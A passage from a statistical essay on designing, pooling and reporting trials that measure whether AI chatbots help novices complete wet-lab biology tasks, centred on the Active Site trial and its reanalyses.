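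The virus production row looks odd because at least four people in the AI arm succeeded without reaching the milestone. Success and the milestone are measured differently, and the team lowered the pass mark for success after the last session but apparently did not change the milestone. A rerun should use only milestones that everyone must reach in order to succeed.

### The furthest step

The team then divided the same four tasks into 22 steps, between five and seven per task, and recorded the furthest step each participant reached. They analysed these records with an ordinal model, which uses the order of the steps without assuming that they are equally far apart. For each step $k$, the model describes the odds of getting at least that far:

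$\log \frac{P(Y \geq k)}{P(Y < k)} = \alpha_k + \beta x$

Here $Y$ is the furthest step reached, $x$ is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the others, and $\alpha_k$ reflects how hard it is to reach step $k$. The effect of AI, $\beta$, is assumed to be the same at every step of a task, so people who fail early also provide evidence about the effect on the whole task.

Under this model, scoring 77 people on the furthest step they reached in the cloning task would provide as much information as scoring about 175 people only on whether they finished (own calculation). The information in a trial is roughly proportional to $1 - \sum p_k^3$, where $p_k$ is the share of participants whose furthest step is $k$. In the AI arm, by the original coding of the task, 17 people never requested materials, 4 requested the wrong ones, 34 requested the right ones but missed the milestone, 10 stopped at the milestone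 and 12 succeeded. The formula gives 0.90 for these five groups, compared with 0.39 for success or failure alone.

Across the four tasks, the model's posterior probability that AI helped people get further, meaning the probability after taking the data into account, ranged from 81% to 96%. When the starting assumptions are weak, 96% corresponds roughly to a one-sided p-value of 0.04, and 81% to one of 0.19. The ordinal results are therefore somewhat stronger than the milestone results, but less conclusive than they first appear.

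The AI arm was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than being ahead in 21 of 22 independent tests, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. If a few more people in the AI arm start a task, that can put the arm ahead at several steps in a row.

The single exception was the last step of cloning, which shows the main weakness of using early steps as a measure. In cloning, the odds ratio for AI was 1.3 at the milestone but 0.8 for success, whereas in cell culture the two ratios were 1.7 and 1.8 (own calculations). A constant $\beta$ fits cell culture well and cloning badly, although with so few successes the discrepancy could be due to chance. Of the people who reached the cloning milestone, 12 of 22 with AI went on to succeed, compared with 14 of 18 without it. Perhaps AI helped some weaker participants reach the milestone, but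 they did not get past it. If so, counting early steps would exaggerate how much AI increases the number of people who finish.

### Time to success

When the outcome is time to success, someone who succeeds in week three also counts for more than someone who succeeds in week eight, whereas a yes-or-no outcome treats them alike. The earlier finding that people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner is a difference in restricted mean survival time, the average number of days a person spends without having succeeded, up to a cut-off of 53 days. This average was 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 days without it.

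Someone who never succeeds counts as taking the full 53 days, so the six-day difference reflects both a higher success rate with AI and faster completion among those who succeeded. Based on the published averages and success rates, successful participants took about 24 days with AI and 28 without it (own calculation, which ignores early leavers). Much of the six-day difference therefore comes from the higher success rate.

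Combining the two effects makes the comparison more sensitive. For cell culture, analysing time gave as strong a statistical result as comparing success rates would have given with about 1.8 times as many participants. If the true difference is six days, a rerun of the same size has about a 76% chance of finding a significant effect on time, compared with 53% for the success rate (own calculations).

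The method did not help on the harder tasks, because so few people completed all three core tasks that both arms averaged about 52 of a possible 53 days. It also stops counting people when they drop out, whereas the main analysis treats them as failures, so it assumes that dropouts would have done about as well as those who stayed. Because participants worked on several tasks in parallel, Hong and colleagues treat time as a sign of general efficiency rather than of speed on one task.

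A six-day difference may not matter to a safety team. Someone planning an attack probably has more than eight weeks, and a model that only speeds up people who would have succeeded without it doesn't increase the number of capable people.

### Pooling the five tasks

The team also analysed all five tasks together. The simplest way to do so is to assume that AI has the same effect on each task and average the results. The opposite approach is to analyse each task separately, which leaves every estimate very uncertain. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each task's estimate towards the average, and pulls hardest on the least precise estimates:

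$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{task's own result} + (1 - w) \times \text{average}, \quad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$

Here $s$ is the standard error of the task's own result, and $\tau$ measures how much the true effect varies between tasks. The table applies this formula to the trial's odds ratios (own calculations, simplified by treating the tasks as if different people had done them):

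| Task | No pooling | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.3$ | $\tau = 0$ (full pooling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| Cell culture | 1.79 | 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.40 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.40 |
| Virus production | 1.65 | 1.60 | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| RNA quantification | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.44 | 1.40 |

People with AI did worse at cloning than people without it. The pooled estimate for cloning may also fall below 1, depending on $\tau$, but five tasks provide very little information about it. Results in this trial differ between tasks no more than chance would produce, which is compatible with a $\tau$ of zero but also with a fairly large one.

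When the data can't settle a question like this, a Bayesian model relies on its prior, a statement of which values are plausible before anyone sees the data. Hong and colleagues describe their priors as weakly informative, meaning that they exclude only unreasonable values. Such a prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but even a mild one can affect the result when there are only nine successes. For example, combining the primary result alone with a prior that puts 95% of its probability on risk ratios between about 0.4 and 2.7 would narrow the interval from 0.24–2.62 to about 0.42–1.99 (own calculation). A developer could then announce that the trial had excluded a doubling, although that conclusion would depend as much on the prior as on the participants' results.

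The published model also allows for differences in skill between participants, which greatly improved its predictions of results left out of the fitting. On a scale where higher is better, the two versions that included individual skill scored −309 and −311, and the two without it scored −363 and −365. This is strong evidence that participants differ in skill. Sharing information between tasks barely changed the score, so the data provide almost no evidence about whether pooling the tasks was right.

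The model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and its prior are right, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that interval. For the core tasks the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, but the raw risk ratio for completing all three was 0.79. Without pooling, the trial would have needed nearly four times as many participants to produce an interval as narrow as the one for the core tasks (own calculation).

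Most of that improvement is at the lower end of the interval, which makes it less plausible that AI hinders novices. The upper end fell only from 2.62 to 2.35, so the analysis did not rule out a doubling.

Hong and colleagues chose the pooled and stepwise analyses after the fact, knowing that few people had completed the tasks. They picked the model that predicted best rather than the one with the largest effect, which offers some protection against cherry-picking. Even so, a team with a disappointing primary result has a reason to look for another analysis, and this one moved the estimate from below 1 to above 1. Researchers repeating the trial could easily remove this doubt by registering the same models, priors and step definitions before they start. They would still have to explain why a safety decision should depend on a "typical" task when an attacker would need to complete all of them.

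### Adjusting for ability

In the Active Site trial, each additional standard deviation on a non-verbal reasoning test was associated with 1.91 times the odds of success in cell culture (95% interval 1.24 to 2.94). Adjusting for such scores can remove some of the variation in results that has nothing to do with AI. It also corrects for one arm getting stronger reasoners by chance.

A relationship of that strength explains roughly 9% of the variation in cell culture success, so adjusting for it would cut the required sample only modestly, from about 158 to 144 people per arm (own calculation). At Active Site's average cost of $12,400 per participant, the saving would still easily pay for a short test.

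The team gave the test at the end of the study, to 127 people, so it couldn't include most of those who had left. Eight weeks of work with or without a chatbot might also have affected the scores. A rerun should test everyone before assigning them to arms, and register which scores it will adjust for. Adjusting for prior biology experience, the obvious choice, would have been useless here, since its odds ratio was 1.02. The number of YouTube searches had a higher odds ratio, 1.45, but a rerun shouldn't adjust for it, because having AI may change how much people search. Adjusting for something that AI affects can remove part of the effect the trial is meant to measure.

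### When the records are wrong

Using more steps also means relying on more records, some of which may be misleading. The coding error that Rodriguez and colleagues found in November 2026 concerned one step of the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a method for joining them. Participants could do this entirely on a computer, so a model should have been especially useful for it.

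The original coding showed that 60 people in the AI arm requested materials, 56 of them requested the right ones, and 12 of those succeeded. This suggested that most people failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct. The reanalysis used laboratory notebooks to find out what each person had put together in their last attempt. Only 33 had used the right pieces, and 4 of those had used the wrong method, which left 29 people with a combination and method that could have worked.

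The success rate at the hands-on stage therefore rises from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). This weakens the case that hands-on skill was the main barrier, but Rodriguez and colleagues note that nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway.

In an ordinal analysis, coding errors that were equal in both arms mostly make the difference between the arms harder to detect. If people with AI were more likely to request extra pieces just in case, the errors make AI look more helpful than it was. Either way, a rerun should code what people used instead of what they asked for.

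The 2026 models no longer make several of the old mistakes, and they handle badly written prompts much better. Suppose all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and followed it, and 41% of them had then succeeded. The AI arm would have had about 25 successes in cloning instead of 12, a rate of 32% compared with 18% in the internet-only arm. A trial of the same size would have about 63% power to detect that difference (own calculations). This scenario is optimistic because the people who chose correctly in 2025 may also have been better at lab work. But it suggests that better advice on a single step could produce an effect large enough for a small rerun to detect.

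### Description instead of significance

Romero-Severson and colleagues reject formal hypothesis testing in uplift studies. They want researchers to record the number and type of mistakes at each stage instead, and to give observations of how people use the model the same weight as success counts. They also recommend splitting the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In the Active Site trial, by contrast, 58 people could never try virus production because they had not passed cell culture. Giving them healthy cells would have provided 58 more attempts to learn from, but researchers would have learned less about who could have done the whole sequence alone.

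The objection that people vary too much for such tests seems wrong for a randomised trial. Differences between people increase the number of participants needed, but they don't systematically favour either arm.

Their alternative rule for choosing a sample size is also weak. They suggest an AI arm of about $1/q$ people, where $q$ is the probability that a real attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If a dedicated attacker has a 1% chance of giving up, the arm needs about 100 people. They link this to detecting successes that occur about 1% of the time. But with 100 people, the chance of observing at least one such success is only 63%, and raising it to 95% takes 299 people (own calculation). The rule also doesn't account for the internet-only arm.

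The case for using description to make discoveries is stronger. The reanalysis of the cloning task, for example, is more informative about what a 2026 model might do than the primary p-value of 0.76. Observing participants can also suggest safeguards. After seeing how much their volunteers struggled with common laboratory equipment, Romero-Severson and colleagues mention training models to refuse specific instructions for operating it.

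A developer can't decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards from a list of mistakes alone, but it doesn't need a significance test either. If the probabilities in the pooled analysis follow a roughly lognormal curve, the chance that mid-2025 models at least doubled success on a typical task was about 13%, and the chance that they helped at all was about 85% (own calculation). A developer could decide in advance what probability of a doubling it would accept, and strengthen safeguards if the estimate exceeded it. To make that estimate, it would need a comparison between the arms and a defensible prior. The descriptive record would help it judge how soon the answer might change.

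### Cheaper substitutes

The cheapest substitutes involve no human participants. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 real decisions about which experiment to run next. The two best agents met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A novice may not know which hint to give, so scores like these can show where a model is likely to fail a user, but they don't measure how much it helps.

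Having each participant alternate between working with and without AI makes a small group more informative, because it compares people with themselves. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which gave novices eight sets of digital biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated over two months. Another 47 with science and programming experience mostly did one long task each, either with or without AI. Alternating wouldn't work well in laboratory trials, because someone who has learned cell culture with AI can't unlearn it before trying again without AI.

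AI access multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues also describe this odds ratio as 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The one exception to this benefit was a long virology design task, on which people with AI scored 0.53 and people without it 0.58. Everyone had the key scientific paper for that task, which may have left AI with less to add. Mistakes in the instructions and some model refusals make the result less reliable.

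Participants in this study used several of the same models as those in Active Site's wet-lab trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The models produced a large gain on computer-based tasks but no sign of one on the wet-lab trial's primary endpoint. The comparison is rough because the participants and tasks differed, but it is a strong reason not to use digital uplift as an estimate of laboratory uplift.

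METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a piece of AI training software run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the pilot measured performance continuously, even participants who never reached the best result contributed information.

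Comparing two models avoids the need to recruit participants who are willing to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more software developers declined to join an earlier METR trial because they didn't want to work without AI. This probably made AI look less helpful than it was. As more students come to rely on chatbots, wet-lab trials may have the same problem.

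Without an internet-only arm, however, the comparison could show that the risk had grown but couldn't measure uplift. Suppose a wet-lab trial showed with no uncertainty that a 2026 model doubles the success rate achieved with the 2025 models. Active Site's interval for the older models' risk ratio compared with the internet alone is 0.24 to 2.62, so the new model's ratio could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5.2 (own calculation).

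Computer-based trials are most useful for the parts of laboratory work that people already do on a computer. Choosing the DNA pieces for cloning is one of them, and 31 of the 60 people who requested materials in the AI arm got either the pieces or the method wrong. Paying 300 novices for a four-hour test of that step would cost about $31,500 at the $26.25 an hour that Active Site offered in 2026, which is less than the average cost of three participants in the 2025 trial (own calculation). Such a test could show within days whether a new model prevents these errors, and a later rerun could then use its bench time for the steps that must be done by hand.

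## Combining several small trials

Suppose AI doubles the share of novices who complete the core tasks, from 6.6% to 13.2%, and three teams each rerun the Active Site trial with 76 people per arm. Each rerun has about a 39% chance of a significant result, so there is about a 23% chance that none of the three will produce one (0.61³, own calculation). Someone who only counted significant results would then probably conclude that AI does not help.

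Vote counting means judging whether an effect exists by how many trials found a significant result. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, lists it among the unacceptable ways to combine studies, because it treats a trial that was too small to find an effect as evidence against one. If a majority of trials must be significant, the chance of detecting the doubling falls from 39% with one trial to 34% with three and 25% with nine (own calculations).

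Counting only which arm came out ahead in each trial, whether or not the difference was significant, is legitimate but crude. If AI made no difference, the AI arm would still come out ahead in all four trials about one time in 16. That is a p-value of 0.0625, so four trials could never produce a significant result this way.

### Weighting and adding the results

A meta-analysis combines the sizes of the effects instead of the verdicts. The analysts first put every trial's result on the same scale. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, generally recommend ratios over percentage-point differences, because ratios tend to vary less from trial to trial. The analysts then take an average in which more precise trials count for more:

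$\text{pooled effect} = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}, \quad w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$

Here $y_i$ is the logarithm of a trial's risk ratio, $s_i$ is its standard error, and $\tau$ is now the heterogeneity between trials rather than tasks. If AI has the same effect in every trial, $\tau$ is zero. The standard error of the pooled effect is $1/\sqrt{\sum w_i}$. Each ratio compares people within one trial, so a trial that recruited unusually able novices does not distort the average.

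The table combines the original result with three invented reruns, assuming that $\tau$ is zero (own calculations):

| Trial | Successes with AI (of 77) | Successes without AI (of 76) | Risk ratio | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, 2025 | 4 | 5 | 0.79 | 18% |
| Invented rerun A | 10 | 5 | 1.97 | 28% |
| Invented rerun B | 7 | 4 | 1.73 | 21% |
| Invented rerun C | 12 | 6 | 1.97 | 34% |
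| All four | 33 | 20 | 1.63 | |

None of the four trials is significant on its own, but the pooled result is, with a one-sided p-value of 0.038. The 95% interval for the pooled ratio runs from 0.95 to 2.80, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Before any results are known, four pooled trials of this size have about 86% power to detect a doubling if the effect is the same in all of them (own calculation). At that power, a significant pooled result would also exaggerate the effect much less than a significant result from a single small trial.

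However, one of the four results is already known. Active Site recorded four successes with AI and five without, which lowers the average effect. If AI now doubles the success rate, the original plus three reruns would reach significance about 65% of the time, compared with about 76% for the three reruns alone (own calculations). Organisers should therefore decide whether to include the original before they see the new data.

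Pooling also helps to rule out effects. Based on the sample sizes calculated earlier, three pooled trials have enough people to exclude a 6.6-point rise if AI makes no difference, and five have enough to exclude a doubling measured as a ratio.

### When the effect differs between trials

The figure of 86% depends on the effect being the same everywhere. Jackson and Turner (2017), in *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, give formulas for the power when it is not. Applied to four trials with 76 people per arm and a one-sided test, the simplest of these gives the following (own calculations):

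| Heterogeneity ($\tau$) | Range of most true effects if the average is a doubling | Power of four trials | 95% interval for the example above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 in every trial | 84% | 0.95 to 2.80 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 to 3.6 | 74% | 0.87 to 2.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 to 6.5 | 54% | 0.70 to 3.51 |

(The first row gives 84% instead of 86% because it uses ratios.) With $\tau$ at 0.3, the pooled result in the example is no longer significant. Jackson and Turner applied their methods to 1,991 medical meta-analyses and found that pooling usually required five or more studies to give reliably more power than the individual studies had.

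Heterogeneity is also an argument for spreading participants over several sites. If $\tau$ is 0.3, four trials with 76 people per arm estimate the average effect with a standard error of 0.30 on the log scale, while one trial with 304 per arm has a standard error of 0.40 (own calculation). The large trial measures the effect in its own laboratory very well but cannot show how the effect varies between laboratories.

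A handful of trials can't show which row of the table applies. The usual estimate of $\tau$ compares the spread of the results with the spread expected from chance alone, and is zero if the results are no more spread out than that. With four trials of this size, the estimate would be zero 48% of the time if the true value were 0.3, and 27% of the time if it were 0.6 (own calculation). It is also zero in the invented example. A significance test for heterogeneity is little better, since it would detect a $\tau$ of 0.6 only about a third of the time. Deeks and colleagues say that analysts should never use such a test to decide whether to allow for heterogeneity.

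Trials that use the same protocol can still give different results. Röver and Friede (2023), in *Investigating the heterogeneity of "study twins"*, looked at pairs of medical trials planned together with essentially identical designs. In one pair, each trial tested a 14-day and a 28-day cycle of an antibiotic. One trial found a significant benefit only for the 14-day cycle, the other only for the 28-day cycle, and experts argued about whether the regions or the patients explained the difference.

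Röver and Friede also calculated that, with two trials, a test for heterogeneity would miss differences in the true effects 89% of the time, even if those effects varied as much as the chance error in each trial. A second Active Site trial that roughly agrees with the first would therefore be weak evidence that the effect is stable.

One response is to widen the interval. The Hartung-Knapp correction replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one that depends on the number of trials: 2.78 for five, 3.18 for four, 4.30 for three and 12.71 for two. It also recalculates the standard error from how much the results differ. In the example, the interval becomes 0.87 to 3.06. The four results happen to be close together, which shrinks the standard error. A common modification prevents this shrinkage and gives an interval of 0.68 to 3.91 (own calculations).

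With two or three trials, the ordinary interval is probably too narrow and the corrected one may be far too wide, so Deeks and colleagues advise analysts to compute both and compare them.

The other response is to use an informative prior for $\tau$. In medicine, analysts can base one on thousands of earlier meta-analyses. Nobody has a comparable record for wet-lab uplift trials, and with so few trials the prior will still influence the result whatever the data are. A prior that allowed values between 0 and 0.6 would give an interval between those in the top and bottom rows of the table. That seems more honest than assuming zero, provided the team registers the prior before the reruns and shows how much the result depends on it.

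### Trials with almost no successes

The weights above come from an approximation that works poorly when successes are rare. Deeks and colleagues warn that problems can appear even when one person in ten succeeds, and Active Site's base rate was lower than that. In the invented example, the Mantel-Haenszel method, whose weights work better with small counts, also gives a ratio of 1.63, so the choice of method hardly matters there.

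The choice of pooling method matters more when an arm has no successes. A rerun with 20 people per arm and a base rate of 6.6% has about a 26% chance of no successes in its internet-only arm. Calculating the risk ratio would then require dividing by zero, so most software adds 0.5 to every count. Suppose a fifth trial had three successes among 20 people with AI and none among 20 without it. Adding 0.5 gives that trial a ratio of 7 and raises the pooled ratio from 1.63 to 1.71. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which can use the raw counts, gives a pooled ratio of 1.78 (own calculations).

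The half-person correction usually pulls results towards no difference. For base rates above 1%, Deeks and colleagues favour logistic regression, an exact method or the Mantel-Haenszel method without the correction.

If nobody succeeds in either group, an analysis of ratios leaves the trial out, because the trial provides no information about which group does better. A safety team should still look at it, because it may rule out a large rise in percentage points. For example, if none of 20 people with AI succeeded, the true success rate with AI is probably below 14% (own calculation, one-sided 95% limit).

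### Agreeing in advance when the evidence suffices

Teams that keep adding trials until they get a clear answer can mislead themselves. If they test the pooled data at the 5% level after each of four trials, a model with no effect has about a 12% chance of looking helpful in at least one of those tests (own calculation).

Pooling two trials can mislead when a surprising result in the first prompted the second, as is often the case. If AI has no effect but the first trial was significant by chance, pooling it with one rerun of the same size gives another significant result about 40% of the time, although the rerun alone would do so only 5% of the time (own calculation). Likewise, in the simulations in *Meta-analyses triggered by previous (false-)significant findings*, the more false positives a meta-analysis included, the more often its overall result was falsely positive.

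A prospective meta-analysis avoids much of this. In *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis*, Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026) describe how teams agree which trials to include and how to analyse them before anyone knows the results. The teams can also agree to use the same outcomes and measurements, which for wet-lab trials would include the pass marks. They write down what will trigger the analysis, such as reaching a stated power and a stated share of the expected data.

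Because Active Site has already published its result, any pooled analysis that includes it would be only partly prospective. For such cases, Seidler and colleagues suggest a main analysis of all the trials and a second analysis of only the new ones.

Teams that want to analyze the data after each trial can use a stricter p-value threshold each time. With four new trials, each as large as Active Site's, a threshold of about 0.019 at every analysis keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. Power to detect a doubling falls from 86% to about 80%, but the teams could stop after one or two trials about half the time, which could save two trials' worth of money and bench space (own calculations).

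This calculation requires a known maximum number of trials. If nobody knows how many there will be, analysts can use the method in *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (ter Schure and Grünwald, 2021) to update the pooled result after every new observation without inflating the false positive rate, but the confidence interval is wider. According to *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (2026), the method is inefficient when there is a maximum sample size or the analysts control the stopping rule. It therefore suits independent teams in several countries better than one organisation with a budget for four rounds.

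Teams also need to agree on who sees the interim results and what happens after that. In a group of trials on oxygen levels for premature babies, not all teams shared their interim data, and only some of the trials stopped early.

None of this could have shortened the 2025 trial, because Hong and colleagues randomly assigned all 153 participants in a single batch and everyone worked through the same eight weeks. The team had already spent the money for every participant by the time the first full results were available. Starting everyone together exposes both arms to the same conditions and the same new models on the same dates. Splitting a larger trial into rounds keeps most of that advantage and lets the team stop between rounds.

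The "continuous" trial in Righetti's essay for METR goes further by recruiting without a break while policymakers need constant evidence. A laboratory with 160 places could start about 20 people a week, ten in each arm. It would need about 25 weeks to recruit enough people to detect a doubling, and another eight for the last of them to finish. Detecting a tripling would take about 16 weeks in total (own calculations from the earlier sample sizes). A continuous trial could therefore give a fairly prompt warning of a large jump in uplift, but a smaller jump would take so long to detect that the model would probably be out of date by then.

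### When the AI changes between trials

A rerun of the Active Site trial with 2026 models tests a different treatment and so estimates a different effect, whereas a series of drug trials tests the same drug each time. The AI models changed even during the original trial, when GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available.

Suppose three equally precise trials test AI models from successive years, and the true risk ratios are 1, 2 and 4. The pooled estimate would be about 2, half the risk ratio for the newest model, which is the one a release decision concerns. A random-effects model would widen the interval but leave the average at 2. It treats the differences between trials as random, but here they follow a trend.

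For now, it makes more sense to pool only trials of the same generation of models, and show the others alongside, than to estimate the trend by regressing the effect on the date of the model. Deeks and colleagues advise against this kind of regression with fewer than ten trials, and it could not separate the effect of better models from the effect of participants' greater skill in using them.

Older results are still useful, but a series of trials that found no uplift goes out of date much faster than a series that found some. If a 2025 model clearly helped novices, a stronger 2026 model with the same access and safeguards probably does too. The failure of a 2025 model to help them is only weak evidence about its successor.

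Some quantities don't depend on the model, so teams can pool them across model generations. The most useful is the base rate. Adding the internet-only arms of the three invented reruns to Active Site's would give 20 successes in 304 and narrow the plausible range from 2.8–14.5% to 4.3–9.9% (own calculation). Organisers could then plan the next trial with much more confidence. They could also pool dropout in the internet-only arms and how often the same people pass several tasks.

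### Borrowing an old comparison arm

If the base rate is stable, a new trial could reuse data from an earlier trial's internet-only arm. A rerun of Active Site's trial at its original size would have 39% power to detect a doubling, and adding the 76 internet-only participants from the first trial would raise that to about 51%. Giving AI to all 153 new participants and comparing them only with the old arm would raise power to just 44%, because the comparison arm would still have only 76 people (own calculations).

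The risk is that the new recruits would have done better or worse than the old ones even without AI. Suppose AI has no effect, but the new recruits' true success rate is 10% instead of 6.6%. A rerun that added the old arm to its own would show significant uplift about 12% of the time, and one that relied entirely on the old arm would do so about 20% of the time, compared with the intended 5% (own calculations).

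A change of that size is quite possible. For example, some people excluded by Active Site's summer advertisement are eligible under its autumn 2026 one. The internet also changes as people publish better tutorials, some written with AI. But OpenAI's definition uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so an older comparison arm may match it more closely than a new one.

Statisticians can count each old participant as a fraction of a new one, and reduce the fraction if the old and new results differ. But with about five successes in each group, they will rarely detect a real difference. A comparison of 76 old participants with 76 new ones would detect a change in the success rate from 6.6% to 10% only about 12% of the time (own calculation). Borrowing old data is therefore safest as a secondary analysis, next to a main result that uses only people randomly assigned in the same trial.

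### What teams have to share

Pooling the primary endpoint requires only four numbers from each trial: the number of successes and participants in each arm. The teams also need to confirm that they used the same pass marks and say which generation of models they tested. They don't need to exchange transcripts, notebooks or descriptions of what went wrong, which are the most sensitive parts of a confidential rerun.

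Hong and colleagues pooled results from five tasks. Each participant either passes or fails each task, which gives 32 possible patterns of results. Counts of the people with each pattern in each arm, 64 numbers in all, are enough to fit a model like theirs, which allows for differences in individual skill (own reasoning, for a model without other information about participants). Small counts could still identify someone to colleagues who know how the participants did.

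To adjust for reasoning scores or prior experience, the teams can share a record for every participant, which allows thorough checking but needs a data agreement and sometimes ethics approval. Alternatively, each team can run the same analysis code on its own computers and share only the estimated effect and its standard error. Seidler and colleagues describe both options, along with non-disclosure agreements for results that are not yet public. The second option is easier for confidential trials, but outsiders can't check the underlying records for errors.

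An independent group could pool the trials' results and give them to governments before publication. The World Health Organization's guideline panel received pooled results on COVID-19 treatments in this way. If the group later published combined totals for Active Site's trial and one secret rerun, anyone could subtract Active Site's published counts to get the rerun's exact counts. The pool must include at least two confidential trials to hide their individual results, and with only two, each team could still work out the other's numbers.

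## How to word an inconclusive result

People often call a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, object that the word implies the treatments are equally good, when usually the trial has only failed to find a difference. They describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. If the difference the researchers cared about was real, they had a 5% chance of a significant result, about the same as if there were no difference and they tested at the 5% level. They still concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

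Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect can do harm. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant effect, and doctors were slow to appreciate the main drug, streptokinase. The pooled results showed that treatment cut deaths by 22%. Regulators face the same problem when the suspected effect is a danger. According to *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications*, researchers studying whether a virus threatens wild Pacific salmon rejected three hypotheses about harm to the fish because their results were not significant.

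### How people described the Active Site result

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues accurately report "no significant difference in the primary endpoint" and give both success rates and the p-value. But they leave out the confidence interval for that endpoint, so someone who reads only the abstract can't tell that the data are compatible with AI having more than doubled the success rate. They end the abstract by concluding that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures", without mentioning the uncertainty or defining "substantially". They are more careful in the discussion, where they warn that so few successes "limit informativeness", but fewer people will read that far.

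Active Site writes in its summary that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". Right after the completion rates of 5% and 7%, it gives its best estimate of uplift as between 0.69x and 2.4x. This range matches the interval from the Bayesian model that the team fitted to all five tasks after the trial, but a reader would naturally take it as the uncertainty around the two completion rates. The interval for the primary endpoint is wider at both ends, from 0.24 to 2.62. The upper bound of 2.4x also fits poorly with the conclusion, because 2.4 times as many capable novices would be a large effect by most standards.

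The title of Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, treats the absence of uplift as an established fact to be explained. Their question makes sense for cloning, where they found specific errors. For the primary endpoint, the correct wording is "the trial did not show uplift", not "the trial showed no uplift".

### Four verdicts

Non-significant results are not all alike. As *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, a guide for policymakers, points out, such a result may or may not be inconclusive. To tell which it is, a reader needs the confidence interval and the effect that matters, here written $\Delta$. If $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper ends of the interval for the risk difference, there are four possible verdicts:

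| Verdict | Condition | Invented example with $\Delta$ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift shown | $L > 0$ and $U \geq \Delta$ | 2 to 19 |
| Important uplift ruled out | $L \leq 0$ and $U < \Delta$ | −8 to 4 |
| Both: a real effect too small to matter | $L > 0$ and $U < \Delta$ | 1 to 4 |
| Inconclusive | $L \leq 0$ and $U \geq \Delta$ | −3 to 14 |

The interval is the 90% one, for the same reason as in equivalence testing: it allows a 5% risk of error at each end.

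"Uplift shown" can describe an effect too small to matter. In the first example the true effect could be 2 points, which nobody in that case would act on. To show that the uplift is important, the whole interval must lie above $\Delta$. "Important uplift ruled out" still allows a small uplift. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, separates methods that test for the absence of a meaningful effect, such as confidence intervals, from methods that test for the absence of any effect, such as Bayes factors. This verdict comes from the first kind of method.

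Small trials will rarely show that an effect is real but too small to matter, because the whole interval has to fit between zero and $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is 5 points and the base rate is 6.6%, this takes at least 625 people per arm, even if the estimate falls exactly in the middle (own calculation).

For Active Site's primary endpoint, the 90% interval runs from −8.3 to 5.4 points (own calculation, Newcombe's method). The trial therefore ruled out important uplift if the effect that matters is 15 points, but was inconclusive if it is 5 points. The published 95% interval, which ends at 6.9 points, leads to the same conclusions.

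Thresholds of 5 and 15 percentage points are both defensible. At a base rate of 6.6%, a 5-point rise means about 1.8 times as many successful novices, and a 15-point rise means 3.3 times as many. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices, so someone has to choose a threshold before the data come in.

The verdict can also depend on a single participant. With three successes in the AI arm instead of four, the interval would have ended at 3.7 points, and the trial would have ruled out even a 5-point rise. For cell culture, the verdict depends on whether the 90% or the 95% interval is used. The 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 25.9 points, which counts as showing uplift, while the 95% interval starts below zero, which makes the result inconclusive at either threshold (own calculations). A team should therefore always print the interval next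 to the verdict.

### What the statement has to contain

Medicine has a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) list 30 items, which they chose after surveying 317 people and holding a two-day meeting of experts. In a review covering 16,604 trials, journals that endorse CONSORT reported 25 of 27 items from the earlier checklists more completely. Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove CONSORT was the cause.

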